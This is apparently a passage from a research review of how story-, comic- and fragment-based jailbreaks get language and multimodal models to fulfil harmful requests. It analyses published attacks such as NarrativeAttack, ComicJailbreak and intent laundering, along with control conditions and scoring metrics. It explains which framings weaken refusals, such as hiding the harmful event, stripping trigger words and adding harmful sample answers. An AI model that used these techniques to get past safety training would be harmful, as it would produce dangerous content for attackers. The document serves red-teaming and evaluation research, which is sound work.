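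A model can also recognise harm without refusing. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) strengthened the internal signal that a model uses to recognise harm. Even very large increases did not make the model refuse unless the separate components behind refusal were also active.

Fu and colleagues suggest that reconstructing an aim and judging it may draw on the same limited amount of reasoning. At low effort, GPT-oss-120b did worst on the sets with a missing link, and extra effort helped most on the harder sets. Their explanation is plausible, but the trace analysis is observational. Higher effort can change the style of an answer and the model's chance to correct itself, as well as its recognition of harm. A trace may also omit factors that influenced the answer.

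Safety training designed for reasoning models only partly closes the gap. SafePATH and STAR-1, two safety-tuned versions of a small model, still gave unsafe answers to 18% and 45% of the fragment inputs.

### Answer material and trigger words

Apart from inference, the explicit and fragment versions differ in ways that could account for part of the gap.

One difference between the fragments and the explicit control is that many of the fragments contain parts of an answer, while the control contains only the question. The instructions for writing the fragments allowed specific technical details, and those in the sourdough example supply the ingredients and the steps. A model given the control has to find the harmful information in its own knowledge, while a model given fragments can score 5 largely by tidying them up. Bisconti and colleagues' cyberpunk tales raise the same difficulty because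 they contain a whole harmful procedure. A better control would present the same answer material and state the aim openly. If models then refused, the gap would more likely be due to having to infer the aim.

The other difference is wording. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on alarming words that real attackers would avoid. When they removed such words from AdvBench requests but kept the aim and the details, the average attack success rate over ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. The 100% safety ratio for explicit requests may therefore partly measure how well models react to alarming words. Cutting a request into fragments can remove or dilute those words, which could weaken refusal even if the model easily inferred the aim. Fu and colleagues' check found a hint of harm in about half of their sets. Comparing the safety ratios of sets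 with and without a hint would show how much the hints matter.

Golchin and Wetter also found that over 45% of AdvBench requests are near-copies of others in the set. One hundred such requests carry less information than one hundred independent ones, so the published confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

The gap is still real. Models do fulfil harmful aims from fragments that they would not fulfil as plain requests, and anyone responsible for a model should care about that whatever the cause. But for these reasons, inference cannot explain all of the 40 to 60 points. Fu and colleagues also caution that their three kinds of fragment set differ in the number of fragments as well as in the reasoning they require. The small decline from 60% to 52% is therefore weak evidence that harder inference makes models less safe.

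### From fragments to stories

NarrativeAttack differs from a set of fragments in having characters, a plot and a sequence of scenes, and in including the original request in its last turn. In Fu and colleagues' explicit control, which also includes the request, Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled none of the 100 requests when no text was added. Under NarrativeAttack, 42% of the same model's answers on AdvBench were both unsafe and relevant. The model could read the request in both cases, so a failure to refuse *inferred* aims cannot fully explain NarrativeAttack's success. The story framing or the non-narrative parts of the attack may also contribute. The comparison is rough because the control never directly asks the model to answer the request.

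The spacing of the fragments may also matter in stories. Fu and colleagues compared fragments placed side by side with fragments spread through the text. GPT-oss-120b had a safety ratio of 86% with the fragments side by side and 68% with them spread out, while GPT-oss-20b scored about 73% either way. The scenes of a short story are close together, which might make the aim easier for some models to detect.

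Research on harmless stories gives some idea of how well models fill in missing passages. Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark of 9,142 items, each with a missing passage, from 3,823 texts. GPT-4.1-mini rated each replacement from 1 to 5 on fluency, faithfulness to the context, coherence with the text on both sides, consistency with the story and informativeness. The average over 20 models was 3.80. Two people rated 300 of the replacements, and their scores agreed only moderately with GPT-4.1-mini's.

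In several conditions with stories of five or six sentences, between 10% and 16% of the replacements scored below 2, compared with under 2% in texts of 20 sentences or more. Telling the larger models to reason step by step raised the average score by only 0.6%, whereas a higher reasoning effort setting made GPT-oss-120b much safer. These results loosely fit the idea that reasoning helps a model more with judging an aim than with reconstructing it. The fit is loose because an instruction to reason differs from an effort setting, and the two experiments used different models.

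A good score on this benchmark shows only that the replacement reads well in its place, whereas a hidden-event jailbreak requires the model to recover the particular event that the writer had in mind. The benchmark also has no harmful events and does not measure refusal, so a model that scores well might be either safe or unsafe when the missing event is harmful.

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for components that become more active as a text becomes more story-like. They judged how story-like a text is by its characters, its sequence of events and the world it builds. They then switched off (ablated) those components and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of randomly chosen ones.

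In one test, the model had to choose the sensible ending to a four-sentence story. Switching off the narrative features lowered accuracy in English more than the random ablation did, by 9.1 points in Gemma and 6.4 points in Llama. Accuracy on questions about everyday narratives fell slightly, by 2.8 and 1.6 points, while science questions showed no comparable loss. The models' own stories also became less story-like. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which ablation had produced each one, and in 78 pairs the majority found the story from the random ablation more story-like.

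These models therefore have internal features that help them follow a plot, although many of the features seem to respond to punctuation or grammar. It is less clear whether the same features help a model fill gaps. Liu and colleagues got mixed results from three tests of confabulation, in which a model supplies plausible but unsupported material. They did not measure refusal, and they used small models without the safety training of a commercial chatbot. Their method would still be useful for studying hidden-event stories. If switching off narrative features in a safety-trained model restored its refusals, that would be direct evidence that the story itself weakens them.

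*When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on unstated meaning. The researchers tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, all newer than the models in Fu and colleagues' study. Their attack uses prompts that imply prejudice without stating it, and tries to elicit stereotypes, implicit hate speech and discriminatory code. Its two versions succeeded 77.7% and 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 23.3% for a direct prompt.

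More reasoning helped only a little here. At the highest effort setting, the attack's success rate on Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 95% to 80% for stereotypes, from 88% to 82% for implicit hate and from 70% to 65% for code. GPT-oss-120b benefited much more from reasoning in the fragment test. Social prejudice may be harder to recognise from context than a request for a dangerous procedure, or the attack may make the task seem legitimate to the model.

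The judge counted an attack as successful if the answer contained stereotypical, hateful or discriminatory content. A model will produce such content even if it is only explaining the prejudice behind someone's remark, so some of the counted successes may be analysis that a teacher or a moderator would want. The comparison with the direct prompt also does not isolate the effect of inference, because the direct prompt is a single turn and the attack takes more than one. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to social harms, where the meaning of a sentence depends heavily on shared norms, and leave requests for dangerous technical information to future work.

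## Designing a test that isolates the effect of the story

Story jailbreaks get more harmful answers than plain requests, but they also differ from them in many ways besides having a story. A tester has to change one part of the attack at a time to find out how much the story contributes and whether leaving out the harmful event adds anything.

### Rival explanations

Fu and colleagues' fragment tests suggest that models refuse less reliably when they have to infer a harmful aim. A hidden-event story may avoid a refusal for the same reason, since the model has to infer the event instead of being asked about it directly.

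But the model may be responding to the task instead. When a user asks it to finish a comic, play a guessing game or analyse a plot, it may focus on doing that well and give less weight to what the content is for. If so, the jailbreak should also work with a story that hides nothing.

The attack could also succeed because it uses pictures. If safety training covers text better than images, a model might refuse a request in words but accept it in a drawing. In that case, the same story told in words should succeed much less often.

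The story may add nothing to a jailbreak's success rate. A sample answer, an instruction not to refuse, or a second attempt can each raise that rate without a plot.

Several of these explanations may be true at once, and each may contribute more in some models than in others. A developer needs to know how much each contributes, because an image filter doesn't stop an attack that works as a guessing game, and training on implied aims may not stop one that works through a harmful sample answer.

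### Comparisons that separate them

The table below lists the conditions for the cake story, with its harmless request about what to do if a dog has eaten a whole cake. Everything outside the story is the same in every row, including the list of questions, any sample answer and the number of attempts.

| Condition | What the model sees before the last turn | What the comparison separates |
|---|---|---|
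| Full story | A dog near a cake, then the dog with icing on its muzzle | (the result to explain) |
| No story | Nothing | The story from the rest of the attack |
| Unrelated story | A woman leaving home without an umbrella, then the woman soaked | This story from any story |
| Setup only | The dog near the cake | Combining two scenes from taking a hint from one |
| Resolution only | The dog with icing on its muzzle | The same |
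| Event stated | Both cake scenes, and a sentence saying that the dog ate the cake | Inferring the event from being told it |
| One channel | The cake scenes in words only, or in pictures only | The story from the pictures |

The no-story condition is a fairer baseline than the plain request because it removes only the scenes. The unrelated story removes even less, because the model still follows a plot and can infer an event (it rained) that has no bearing on the request. If the attack succeeds as often with the umbrella story as with the cake story, the cake story adds nothing that another story would not. If the success rate drops, the particular story matters. The model could still be choosing the option that matches the story's topic, so the list also needs wrong options that fit the scenes.

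Adding a sentence that states the harmful event tests the effect of leaving it out. The sentence should be as neutral as possible, since alarming words can trigger a refusal on their own.

Each condition also needs a harmless request on the same subject and in the same form. If the unrelated story lowers the success rate, the model may have become more careful, or it may have lost track of the task. If it has lost track, it will answer the harmless request badly too.

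All conditions should use the same set of requests. The tester can then compare two conditions by counting how many requests change from a safe answer to an unsafe one and how many change the other way. This usually detects a small effect better than comparing the percentage of unsafe answers in each condition.

If the model works by combining the scenes, the two together should add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Writing *r* for the success rate,

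$$I=r(\text{both})-r(\text{setup})-r(\text{resolution})+r(\text{neither})$$

where "neither" is the no-story condition. A positive *I* means that the scenes reinforce each other. A negative *I* means that they overlap, so that either one does much of the work of both.

### NarrativeAttack's own comparisons

Guo and colleagues ran some of these comparisons on Janus-Pro, a small open model from DeepSeek. On the 400 HarmBench requests, the full story produced unsafe answers to 91.25%, the setup scene alone to 88.25% and the resolution scene alone to 89.25%. Removing a scene therefore reduced the number of unsafe answers by at most 12. Treating the conditions as independent samples gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so this three-point difference could be due to chance.

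That result is surprising for an attack that supposedly depends on combining the scenes. In the cake example, most of the evidence came from the second picture, so a model using the same reasoning should do much worse without the resolution scene.

The paper gives no rate for "neither", but the other three numbers limit what that rate could show. Putting them into the formula gives *I* = *r*(neither) − 86.25%. So the scenes reinforce each other only if the rest of the attack already succeeds more than 86.25% of the time with no scenes at all, and in that case the whole story adds less than five points. If the rest of the attack does worse than that, the story may add a lot, but either half of it is nearly as good as the whole. (A success rate cannot pass 100%, which can distort a sum like this one. Redoing it in log-odds, a scale without that ceiling, only moves the threshold to 85.7%.)

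Either way, combining the two scenes explains little of the attack's success on this model. But Janus-Pro is an easy target that gave unsafe answers to 49.75% of the plain HarmBench requests. The attack might need both scenes to work on a more cautious model. Each scene might also reveal the topic by itself, because the model that writes the scenes is given the original request.

The list of questions gives another way to vary how much the target model must work out. In the first version of the paper, Guo and colleagues fixed the length of the list and allowed a single attempt. These are the success rates on AdvBench for Janus-Pro and for BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance:

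| Harmless questions on the list | Janus-Pro | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.79% | 66.28% |
| 1 | 58.00% | 81.00% |
| 3 | 45.47% | 80.15% |
| 7 | 36.99% | 76.00% |

Janus-Pro did best when the original request was the only question, which left it nothing to infer. With a longer list, it seems to have picked the wrong question much of the time. In the revised paper's breakdown of failures on the AdvBench requests that reached the longest list, 29 of Janus-Pro's 30 failures were wrong choices, while 26 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 28 were safe answers, generally given after it had found the right question. Any test of hidden-event stories should record the choice and the answer separately, because a success rate alone doesn't show whether a model refused or was confused.

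BAGEL's rate rose by about 15 points when one harmless question was added to the list. Repeating the test with an unrelated story would show whether the model was relying more on the story or the longer list was hiding the harmful question better. An unrelated story would give the model no cue to pick the harmful question, but the list would still hide that question as well as before.

The first version also contains something close to a no-story control. The model drew a picture of the request and then received the request as a plain question, with no plot or guessing game. This succeeded only slightly less often than the full attack on Janus-Pro, but much less often on BAGEL, so the story may be nearly unnecessary for attacking Janus-Pro. The control is rough because it removes the game along with the story and replaces them with a picture of the request.

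Besides the switch to a harmless sample answer, two other changes that left the story alone had larger effects than removing a scene:

- Putting the scenes and the question into one message cut Janus-Pro's rate on AdvBench from 92.68% to 37.57%, while BAGEL's stayed at 89.6%. Guo and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each model's chat format marks who is speaking.
- Having a different model write the harmless questions cut BAGEL's rate on HarmBench from 90.75% to 81.25%.

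These changes involve different models and test sets, so their effects are only roughly comparable with the effect of removing a scene. The source of the pictures made little difference.

Neither version of the paper tests the same last turn without the story or with an unrelated one. The results show that the full attack works on these models, but not that the hidden event is what makes it work, and the Janus-Pro results suggest that it isn't. A developer who reproduces the attack on another model should test both conditions before concluding that the model is vulnerable to stories.

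### ComicJailbreak as a worked example

ComicJailbreak, the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, is the best example so far of how to build such a test, although it doesn't hide an event. It starts from 200 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on similarly sensitive subjects, all from existing test sets. Its five comic formats show a character writing an article, giving a speech, following a guide, posting a message or writing code. A language model shortened each goal to fit the third panel, and people checked every version and dropped those that changed the meaning. Most goals fit several formats, so the 300 goals became 1,167 comics.

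Within each format, the first two panels are the same for every goal and, by rule, contain nothing specific to the goal. The comics are therefore close to the unrelated-story condition in the table above. A model cannot infer the harmful goal from the opening panels, so any effect the comics have does not depend on that inference.

Tan and colleagues gave 20 models the comics, the plain requests, the requests pasted over unrelated images, and a well-known text jailbreak that combines a role with instructions against refusing. They also set the models to give nearly the same answer every time, which leaves little room for lucky retries. These are the shares of harmful goals that succeeded for seven of the models:

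| Model | Plain text | Known text jailbreak | Best single comic format | Any comic format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.5% | 12.5% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29.0% | 21.0% | 78.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3.0% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.0% | 90.5% | 51.0% | 77.5% |
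| Gemma 3 27B | 19.0% | 95.5% | 72.0% | 93.0% |

The last column counts a goal as a success if any of its comics worked, so the best single format is the fairer comparison. OpenAI, Google and other developers have since released newer models, so the table is more useful for comparing conditions than for judging current products.

The known text jailbreak is a control for ingredients common to ordinary jailbreaks, such as refusal suppression. It worked better than every comic format on Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B. On Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3.5 397B, it did slightly worse than a direct request, yet the comics still worked. Familiar refusal suppression therefore cannot explain the comics' success on those two models. Perhaps their developers had trained them against well-known jailbreak texts, and the training did not carry over to comics.

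Pictures alone cannot explain the attack's success either. On Gemini 3 Pro Preview, requests pasted over unrelated images succeeded at most 10.5% of the time, compared with 29.0% for plain text.

To separate the effect of the story from that of the drawings, Tan and colleagues gave three smaller models the shortened goals with no story, with the story in words, and as comics. The results are comparable because, in all three conditions, an attack counts as a success if it works on any version of the goal.

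| Model | Goal alone | Story in words | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

Words alone account for most of the increase on Gemma and Qwen, while on Llama words and pictures each add a good deal. The first column also shows an increase that doesn't come from the story. Gemma answered 19.5% of the original requests in plain text, and trying several shortened versions and counting any success more than doubled that rate.

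But when Tan and colleagues removed either the first or the second panel, the success rate changed little. Across the three models, it moved by between −2.5 and +6 points, and it rose or stayed the same in five of the six cases. Evidently the attack does not need much of a plot. The shortened prompt still includes a goal in a speech bubble, a role as a comic writer and a blank to fill in, which is arguably too little to call a narrative. Tan and colleagues themselves attribute most of the effect to the goal and the request to complete something.

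Every comic in the study combines a visual story, a role and a completion task. No condition keeps the story and drops the completion task, or keeps the task and drops the story. The paper acknowledges this problem and proposes that follow-up studies add such versions. Separating the two matters a great deal for hidden-event stories, because NarrativeAttack also gives the model a game to complete.

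Most of the 20 models refused fewer harmless goals as comics than in plain text. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused 18% in plain text but only 3% as comics, even though a goal counted as refused if the model declined any of its comics. Gemma 3 12B dropped from 15% to 0%, while GPT-5 rose from 8% to 15%. So the comics seem to make many models less likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. A failure to detect harm would not explain why models refused fewer harmless goals.

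There is a catch in how the study counts refusals. It looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot" in the first sentence of an answer, and a model that is writing a comic may decline in some other way. Part of the drop may therefore come from the counting. (The study also has people check a sample of answers, and they found the automatic judges much less reliable on harmless goals than on harmful ones.)

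The code format's success rates of 26% or less also need careful interpretation, because the format supplied only 87 of the 1,167 comics. Its legible rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that the study divided by all 200 harmful goals. If so, goals with no code version count as failures, and the low rates are weak evidence of how models handle code.

### Two attacks without the key comparison

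Bisconti and colleagues predicted that asking for an analysis of a plot would succeed more often than a direct request or an ordinary piece of fiction with the same meaning, but their paper reports neither comparison. It compares the tales' average success rate of 71.3% with 62% for the group's earlier attack, which put requests into verse. But the two attacks differ in more than literary form, because the tales also supply the harmful procedure. The average therefore doesn't show whether the request for plot analysis causes the models to comply.

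It is also unclear which tales the average covers. One table is described as covering all 40, and three others as covering only the ten that worked best, but all four give about the same overall figure. If each prompt were asked once, success rates would come in steps of 10% for ten prompts or 2.5% for 40, but the rates for individual models include values such as 61% that fit neither. Repeated runs or discarded answers could explain these values. If the average covers only the ten best tales, it overstates what the full set would achieve, so it is safest to treat 71.3% as a possible upper estimate.

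*Sequential Comics for Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Structured Visual Storytelling* reports an ablation in which a single image made from the request succeeded 13% of the time, and a series of comic panels about 60%, counting the best of five attempts. The paper attributes the increase to the sequence, but the panels also convey more information. It explains that image generators tend to turn a harmful request into a bland picture that loses the original meaning, whereas the panels spell out the stages one by one. Showing the same panels in a random order would keep the information and break the plot. Further instructions, including some that discourage refusal, raised the rate to about 79% without any change to the comic.

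### How stories compare with other kinds of attack

A tester with limited time may want to know whether stories deserve priority. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, published a comparison of attack types in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, took 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sent them to eight open models both plainly and in the form of single-message text attacks. Their main measure is the resilience gap,

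$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

where NVR is the share of answers that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The most successful attacks on average were role play and ready-made templates, along with those that wrap a request in some structured format.

Story jailbreaks resemble role play, so the ranking is a reason to take them seriously, but only a mild one, because the benchmark reports broad categories and leaves out attacks that use images or several turns. Maple and colleagues also excluded an attack based on "content framing and deception" because their automatic evaluator could not handle it, and a fictional frame might well belong in that category.

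A gap of under eight points is small compared with ComicJailbreak's results, partly because it averages over all the attacks, including weak ones, whereas ComicJailbreak's highest figures count any success. The mix of models also matters. The three with at most 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the models are robust, that they failed to understand the altered requests, or that they reject anything that looks like a jailbreak. Testing harmless requests in the same formats would help distinguish these explanations, because a robust model would answer them, a confused one would answer them badly, and one that rejects the format would refuse them.

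Maple and colleagues also could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They note that some studies count any answer other than a refusal as a success, while others require the answer to achieve the harmful aim, and that newer models may resist attacks that worked on older ones. A published rate is therefore a poor substitute for running the attack on the model being tested.

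### Using existing test sets

None of the controls requires writing a new attack. The no-story and single-scene conditions only remove material from an existing item, and the unrelated story is harmless by design. Only the condition that states the event adds harmful content, and the added sentence doesn't have to reveal more than the original request does.

The items should come from a published test set with controlled access. Newly written attack prompts make results hard to compare and add to the number of working jailbreaks. Developers can train on fully public prompts, which improves a model's score without making the model more robust. Maple and colleagues give this as a reason for withholding their prompts.

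Research groups differ in how much of their attack material they share. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private but lets authorised auditors and researchers examine them. Tan and colleagues release their benchmark with operational details removed from the most dangerous categories, and restrict the harmful answers to research use. Guo and colleagues publish templates without harmful examples. Bisconti and colleagues publish no prompts and consider requests for access case by case.

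When prompts are kept secret, outsiders cannot rerun them to resolve questions such as the confusion over 40 tales or ten. A sensible compromise for someone responsible for a model is to run both a published set, so that others can compare the result, and a restricted set that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. If the model does much better on the published set than on a restricted set of similar difficulty, it may have learned the published prompts.

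## Scoring whether the answer still addresses the original request

After running an attack, a tester has to decide which answers count as successes. Maple and colleagues, for instance, count every answer that violates their safety standard. This rule suits a developer who wants to know how often a model breaks its policy, but it also includes unsafe answers that don't address the attacker's request.

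### Drift in the prompt and drift in the answer

When an attack rewrites the request, the new prompt can drift from the original. In the cake story, the rewritten version might ask what a host should do when the guests have eaten the whole cake. The model can answer that perfectly without telling the attacker anything about dogs. If the attack keeps the original request, the answer can still drift, for example to how to bake a cake that dogs can eat. A tester can find drift in the prompt by comparing the original and rewritten requests before the model answers, but has to read the answer to find drift there. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* that the attacker's intention can shift at either stage.

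Some attacks may score lower when re-evaluated because their prompts drift from the original request. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-scored 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, using a judge that first picks out the parts of an answer that bear on the original request. Success rates fell well below the originally published ones for some attacks, typically those that restate the request, split it up or keep optimising its wording. Huang and colleagues attribute this to semantic drift, but they infer that from the scores, and their stricter definition of success would also lower the rates.

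Nguyen and colleagues found answers that drifted from the original request when they tested an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Of the 50 answers they read from Vicuna, an older open model, 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated translation as the task. Those 31 answers are useless to the attacker, but a judge that looks only for refusal phrases would count them as successes.

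### The rates and the limits they set on one another

To separate unsafe answers from useful ones, Guo and colleagues use two labels. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labels each answer safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o labels it relevant or not relevant to the original request. Write *u*ᵢ = 1 if the answer to request *i* is unsafe and *v*ᵢ = 1 if it is relevant, and 0 otherwise. The ASR is then the average of the *u*ᵢ. Over *N* requests, the relevant rate (RR) and the relevant attack success rate (RASR) are

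$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\qquad \mathrm{RASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i v_i$$

An answer counts towards RASR only if it has both labels, so RASR cannot exceed either of the other rates. It also has a floor:

$$\max(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}+\mathrm{RR}-1)\ \le\ \mathrm{RASR}\ \le\ \min(\mathrm{ASR},\ \mathrm{RR})$$

If 90% of answers are unsafe and 60% are relevant, between 50% and 60% must be both. If 60% are unsafe and 40% are relevant, RASR, the share that are both, could be anything from 0 to 40%. Multiplying the two rates is an unreliable way to estimate it because the labels tend to go together, since a refusal is not unsafe and barely addresses the request.

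NarrativeAttack has the model choose a question from a list before it answers, which gives a tester one more thing to record. Let *s*ᵢ = 1 if the model selected the original request. The query selection rate (QSR) is the share of requests for which it did, and the compliance after selection rate (CSR) is the share of those cases in which the answer was unsafe:

$$\mathrm{QSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\qquad \mathrm{CSR}=\frac{\sum_i s_i u_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

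The attack success rate then splits into unsafe answers that followed a correct selection and unsafe answers that did not:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\mathrm{QSR}\cdot\mathrm{CSR}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-s_i)\,u_i$$

Since CSR cannot exceed 1, the last term is at least ASR − QSR. So if the success rate is higher than the selection rate, some successes must have come without the original request.

### NarrativeAttack beside its baselines

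Guo and colleagues compared NarrativeAttack with the plain request and four other automated attacks. PAIR has one model refine a prompt over several rounds, guided by another model's scores. ReNeLLM rewords the request and places it inside a scenario. FlipAttack writes the request backwards, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan a conversation. Each cell shows ASR followed by RASR, as percentages.

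On AdvBench:

| Model | Plain request | PAIR | ReNeLLM | FlipAttack | X-Teaming | NarrativeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 12.88 / 4.81 | 76.15 / 13.27 | 70.58 / 5.77 | 33.46 / 0.00 | 66.73 / 4.04 | 94.61 / 72.64 |
| BAGEL | 38.08 / 13.08 | 87.13 / 16.54 | 86.54 / 20.00 | 61.73 / 0.00 | 64.42 / 4.62 | 92.29 / 57.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 / 0.00 | 14.81 / 0.00 | 85.00 / 13.46 | 86.73 / 45.58 | 62.88 / 3.46 | 95.76 / 60.09 |
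| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 / 0.00 | 10.19 / 0.38 | 65.96 / 6.15 | 81.15 / 29.62 | 63.65 / 3.46 | 88.25 / 42.00 |

On HarmBench:

| Model | Plain request | PAIR | ReNeLLM | FlipAttack | X-Teaming | NarrativeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 49.75 / 17.25 | 75.00 / 19.50 | 63.75 / 3.50 | 35.00 / 6.25 | 76.75 / 18.25 | 91.25 / 41.50 |
| BAGEL | 65.75 / 40.00 | 86.75 / 31.50 | 76.50 / 8.75 | 66.50 / 0.00 | 77.25 / 19.75 | 90.75 / 47.00 |
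| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.25 / 20.00 | 15.75 / 1.50 | 81.25 / 11.75 | 86.50 / 58.50 | 75.25 / 27.00 | 91.25 / 64.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.50 / 19.50 | 40.50 / 14.75 | 57.50 / 3.75 | 83.00 / 52.50 | 57.00 / 27.00 | 88.25 / 50.00 |

Requiring answers to be relevant lowers the scores most for attacks that rewrite the request. On AdvBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReNeLLM drew unsafe answers to 65.96% of requests, but only 6.15% were also relevant. PAIR, ReNeLLM and X-Teaming all have a higher average ASR on HarmBench than the plain request but a lower average RASR, which means they drew fewer answers that were both unsafe and relevant.

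FlipAttack shows that an attack can preserve the request and still get an answer that doesn't address it. The reversed text contains every letter of the original, and the Gemini models could usually read it, but BAGEL apparently could not. The judge labelled 61.73% of BAGEL's AdvBench answers unsafe, yet GPT-4o found none of them relevant. Guo and colleagues explain that the two small models either repeated the question or wrote about something unrelated. A classifier might label a repeated harmful question unsafe, which would account for some of the 61.73%.

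NarrativeAttack's unsafe answers address the original request far more often than those from the rewriting attacks, but many still do not. On AdvBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it drew about 460 unsafe answers, and GPT-4o judged only about 220 of them (48%) relevant. The prompt contained the original request word for word, which rules out drift in the prompt. However, the first version of the paper described the attack as working "without semantic drift", and these figures do not support that broader claim.

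The claim in the same version that the attack "consistently surpasses prior approaches" is true for ASR on all four models and both test sets, and for RASR in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is HarmBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where FlipAttack scores 52.50% and NarrativeAttack 50.00%. This difference of ten requests out of 400 does not show that FlipAttack is better, because the margin of error is about seven points either way if the two are treated as independent samples. NarrativeAttack's 5.5-point lead on Gemini 2.0 Flash is also within that margin. The two attacks are therefore roughly level on the Gemini models on HarmBench, but NarrativeAttack is clearly ahead on AdvBench.

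On HarmBench, NarrativeAttack raised BAGEL's unsafe rate by 25 points over the plain request, but raised its relevant unsafe rate by only seven points, from 40% to 47%. The ASR alone would greatly overstate how much the attack adds on this model.

How much of the lost relevance is the attack's doing? The plain requests give a rough check, since they involve no rewriting, no story and no list. Dividing RASR by ASR gives the share of unsafe answers that GPT-4o judged relevant. On HarmBench:

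| Model | Plain request | NarrativeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 35% | 45% |
| BAGEL | 61% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 57% |

Even when the user simply asked the question, GPT-4o judged between 29% and 65% of the unsafe answers irrelevant. NarrativeAttack's shares are not much different. So either these models wander a good deal under any conditions, or one of the judges is making mistakes, and the story itself may cause little of the drift. (The comparison is rough because the plain request and the attack draw unsafe answers to different sets of questions. On AdvBench, the Gemini models gave too few unsafe answers to plain requests to compare.)

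### Successes without the original request

Guo and colleagues also tested a shortened version of the attack that fits into a single turn. On HarmBench, Janus-Pro gave unsafe answers to 301 of 400 requests (75.25%) but selected the original request in only 187 cases (46.75%). At least 114 of the unsafe answers, or 28.5% of all requests, therefore came in cases where the model did not select the original request. The number could be as high as 213, depending on how many correct selections led to safe answers.

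In the same experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the source of the pictures for both models, and ASR exceeded QSR every time, by 26 to 42 points on HarmBench and by 7 to 20 on AdvBench. When BAGEL received Janus-Pro's pictures instead of its own, its QSR on HarmBench fell from 63% to 44%, while its ASR fell only from 88.75% to 85.75%. If the attack worked by getting the model to find the right question, a 19-point drop in QSR should have lowered ASR by more than three points.

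Judge error is one possible cause. A classifier that flags too many harmless answers as unsafe would record successful attacks whichever question the model answered. The high unsafe rate for plain HarmBench requests on Janus-Pro gives some reason to suspect this.

The unsafe text may also appear outside the answer to the chosen question. A model might describe the two scenes in a way that breaks the policy and then give a harmless answer about tides. It might also copy material from the harmful sample answer in the prompt. Replacing that sample with a harmless one lowered the full attack's success rate against Janus-Pro on HarmBench from 91.25% to 80.00%. The harmful sample therefore helps the attack, though perhaps by encouraging the model to comply rather than by giving it text to copy.

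The model may instead have answered the original request without being scored as selecting it, for instance because it paraphrased the question or never named its choice. Results from the full attack suggest that this happens. In the first version of the paper, Janus-Pro gave unsafe answers to 82.5% of HarmBench requests when the original request was the only question on the list. The full attack starts with that list and stops at the first unsafe answer, yet its selection rate is only 79.5%. On AdvBench, the unsafe answer rate is 89.79% and the selection rate is 88.05%. If the runs are comparable, a few answers must have been scored as failing to select the only question on the list. The differences are small and are between figures from different versions of the paper, so scoring is unlikely to explain all 114 cases.

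Reading the answers would settle it. The reader would note which question each answer addresses and which sentence, if any, is unsafe. An answer that addresses the original request without naming it is a scoring problem, and an answer with no unsafe sentence is a judge error. The remaining answers contain unsafe text on some other subject, which is no use to this attacker but which a developer should still want to fix.

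A model can also select the original request and then drift. Combining the rates gives a lower limit on how often it selected the request, gave an unsafe answer and was still off the subject:

$$\text{selected, unsafe and not relevant}\ \ge\ \mathrm{ASR}+\mathrm{QSR}-1-\mathrm{RASR}$$

In the full attack on Janus-Pro, at least 29.25% of HarmBench answers (91.25 + 79.50 − 100 − 41.50), or 117 answers, followed a correct selection and were labeled unsafe, but GPT-4o rated them as not addressing the question. The same minimum for AdvBench is about 10%. Choosing a wrong question cannot explain these answers.

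### Measuring drift with embedding similarity

The cheapest way to measure drift is to compare texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two lists **a** and **b**:

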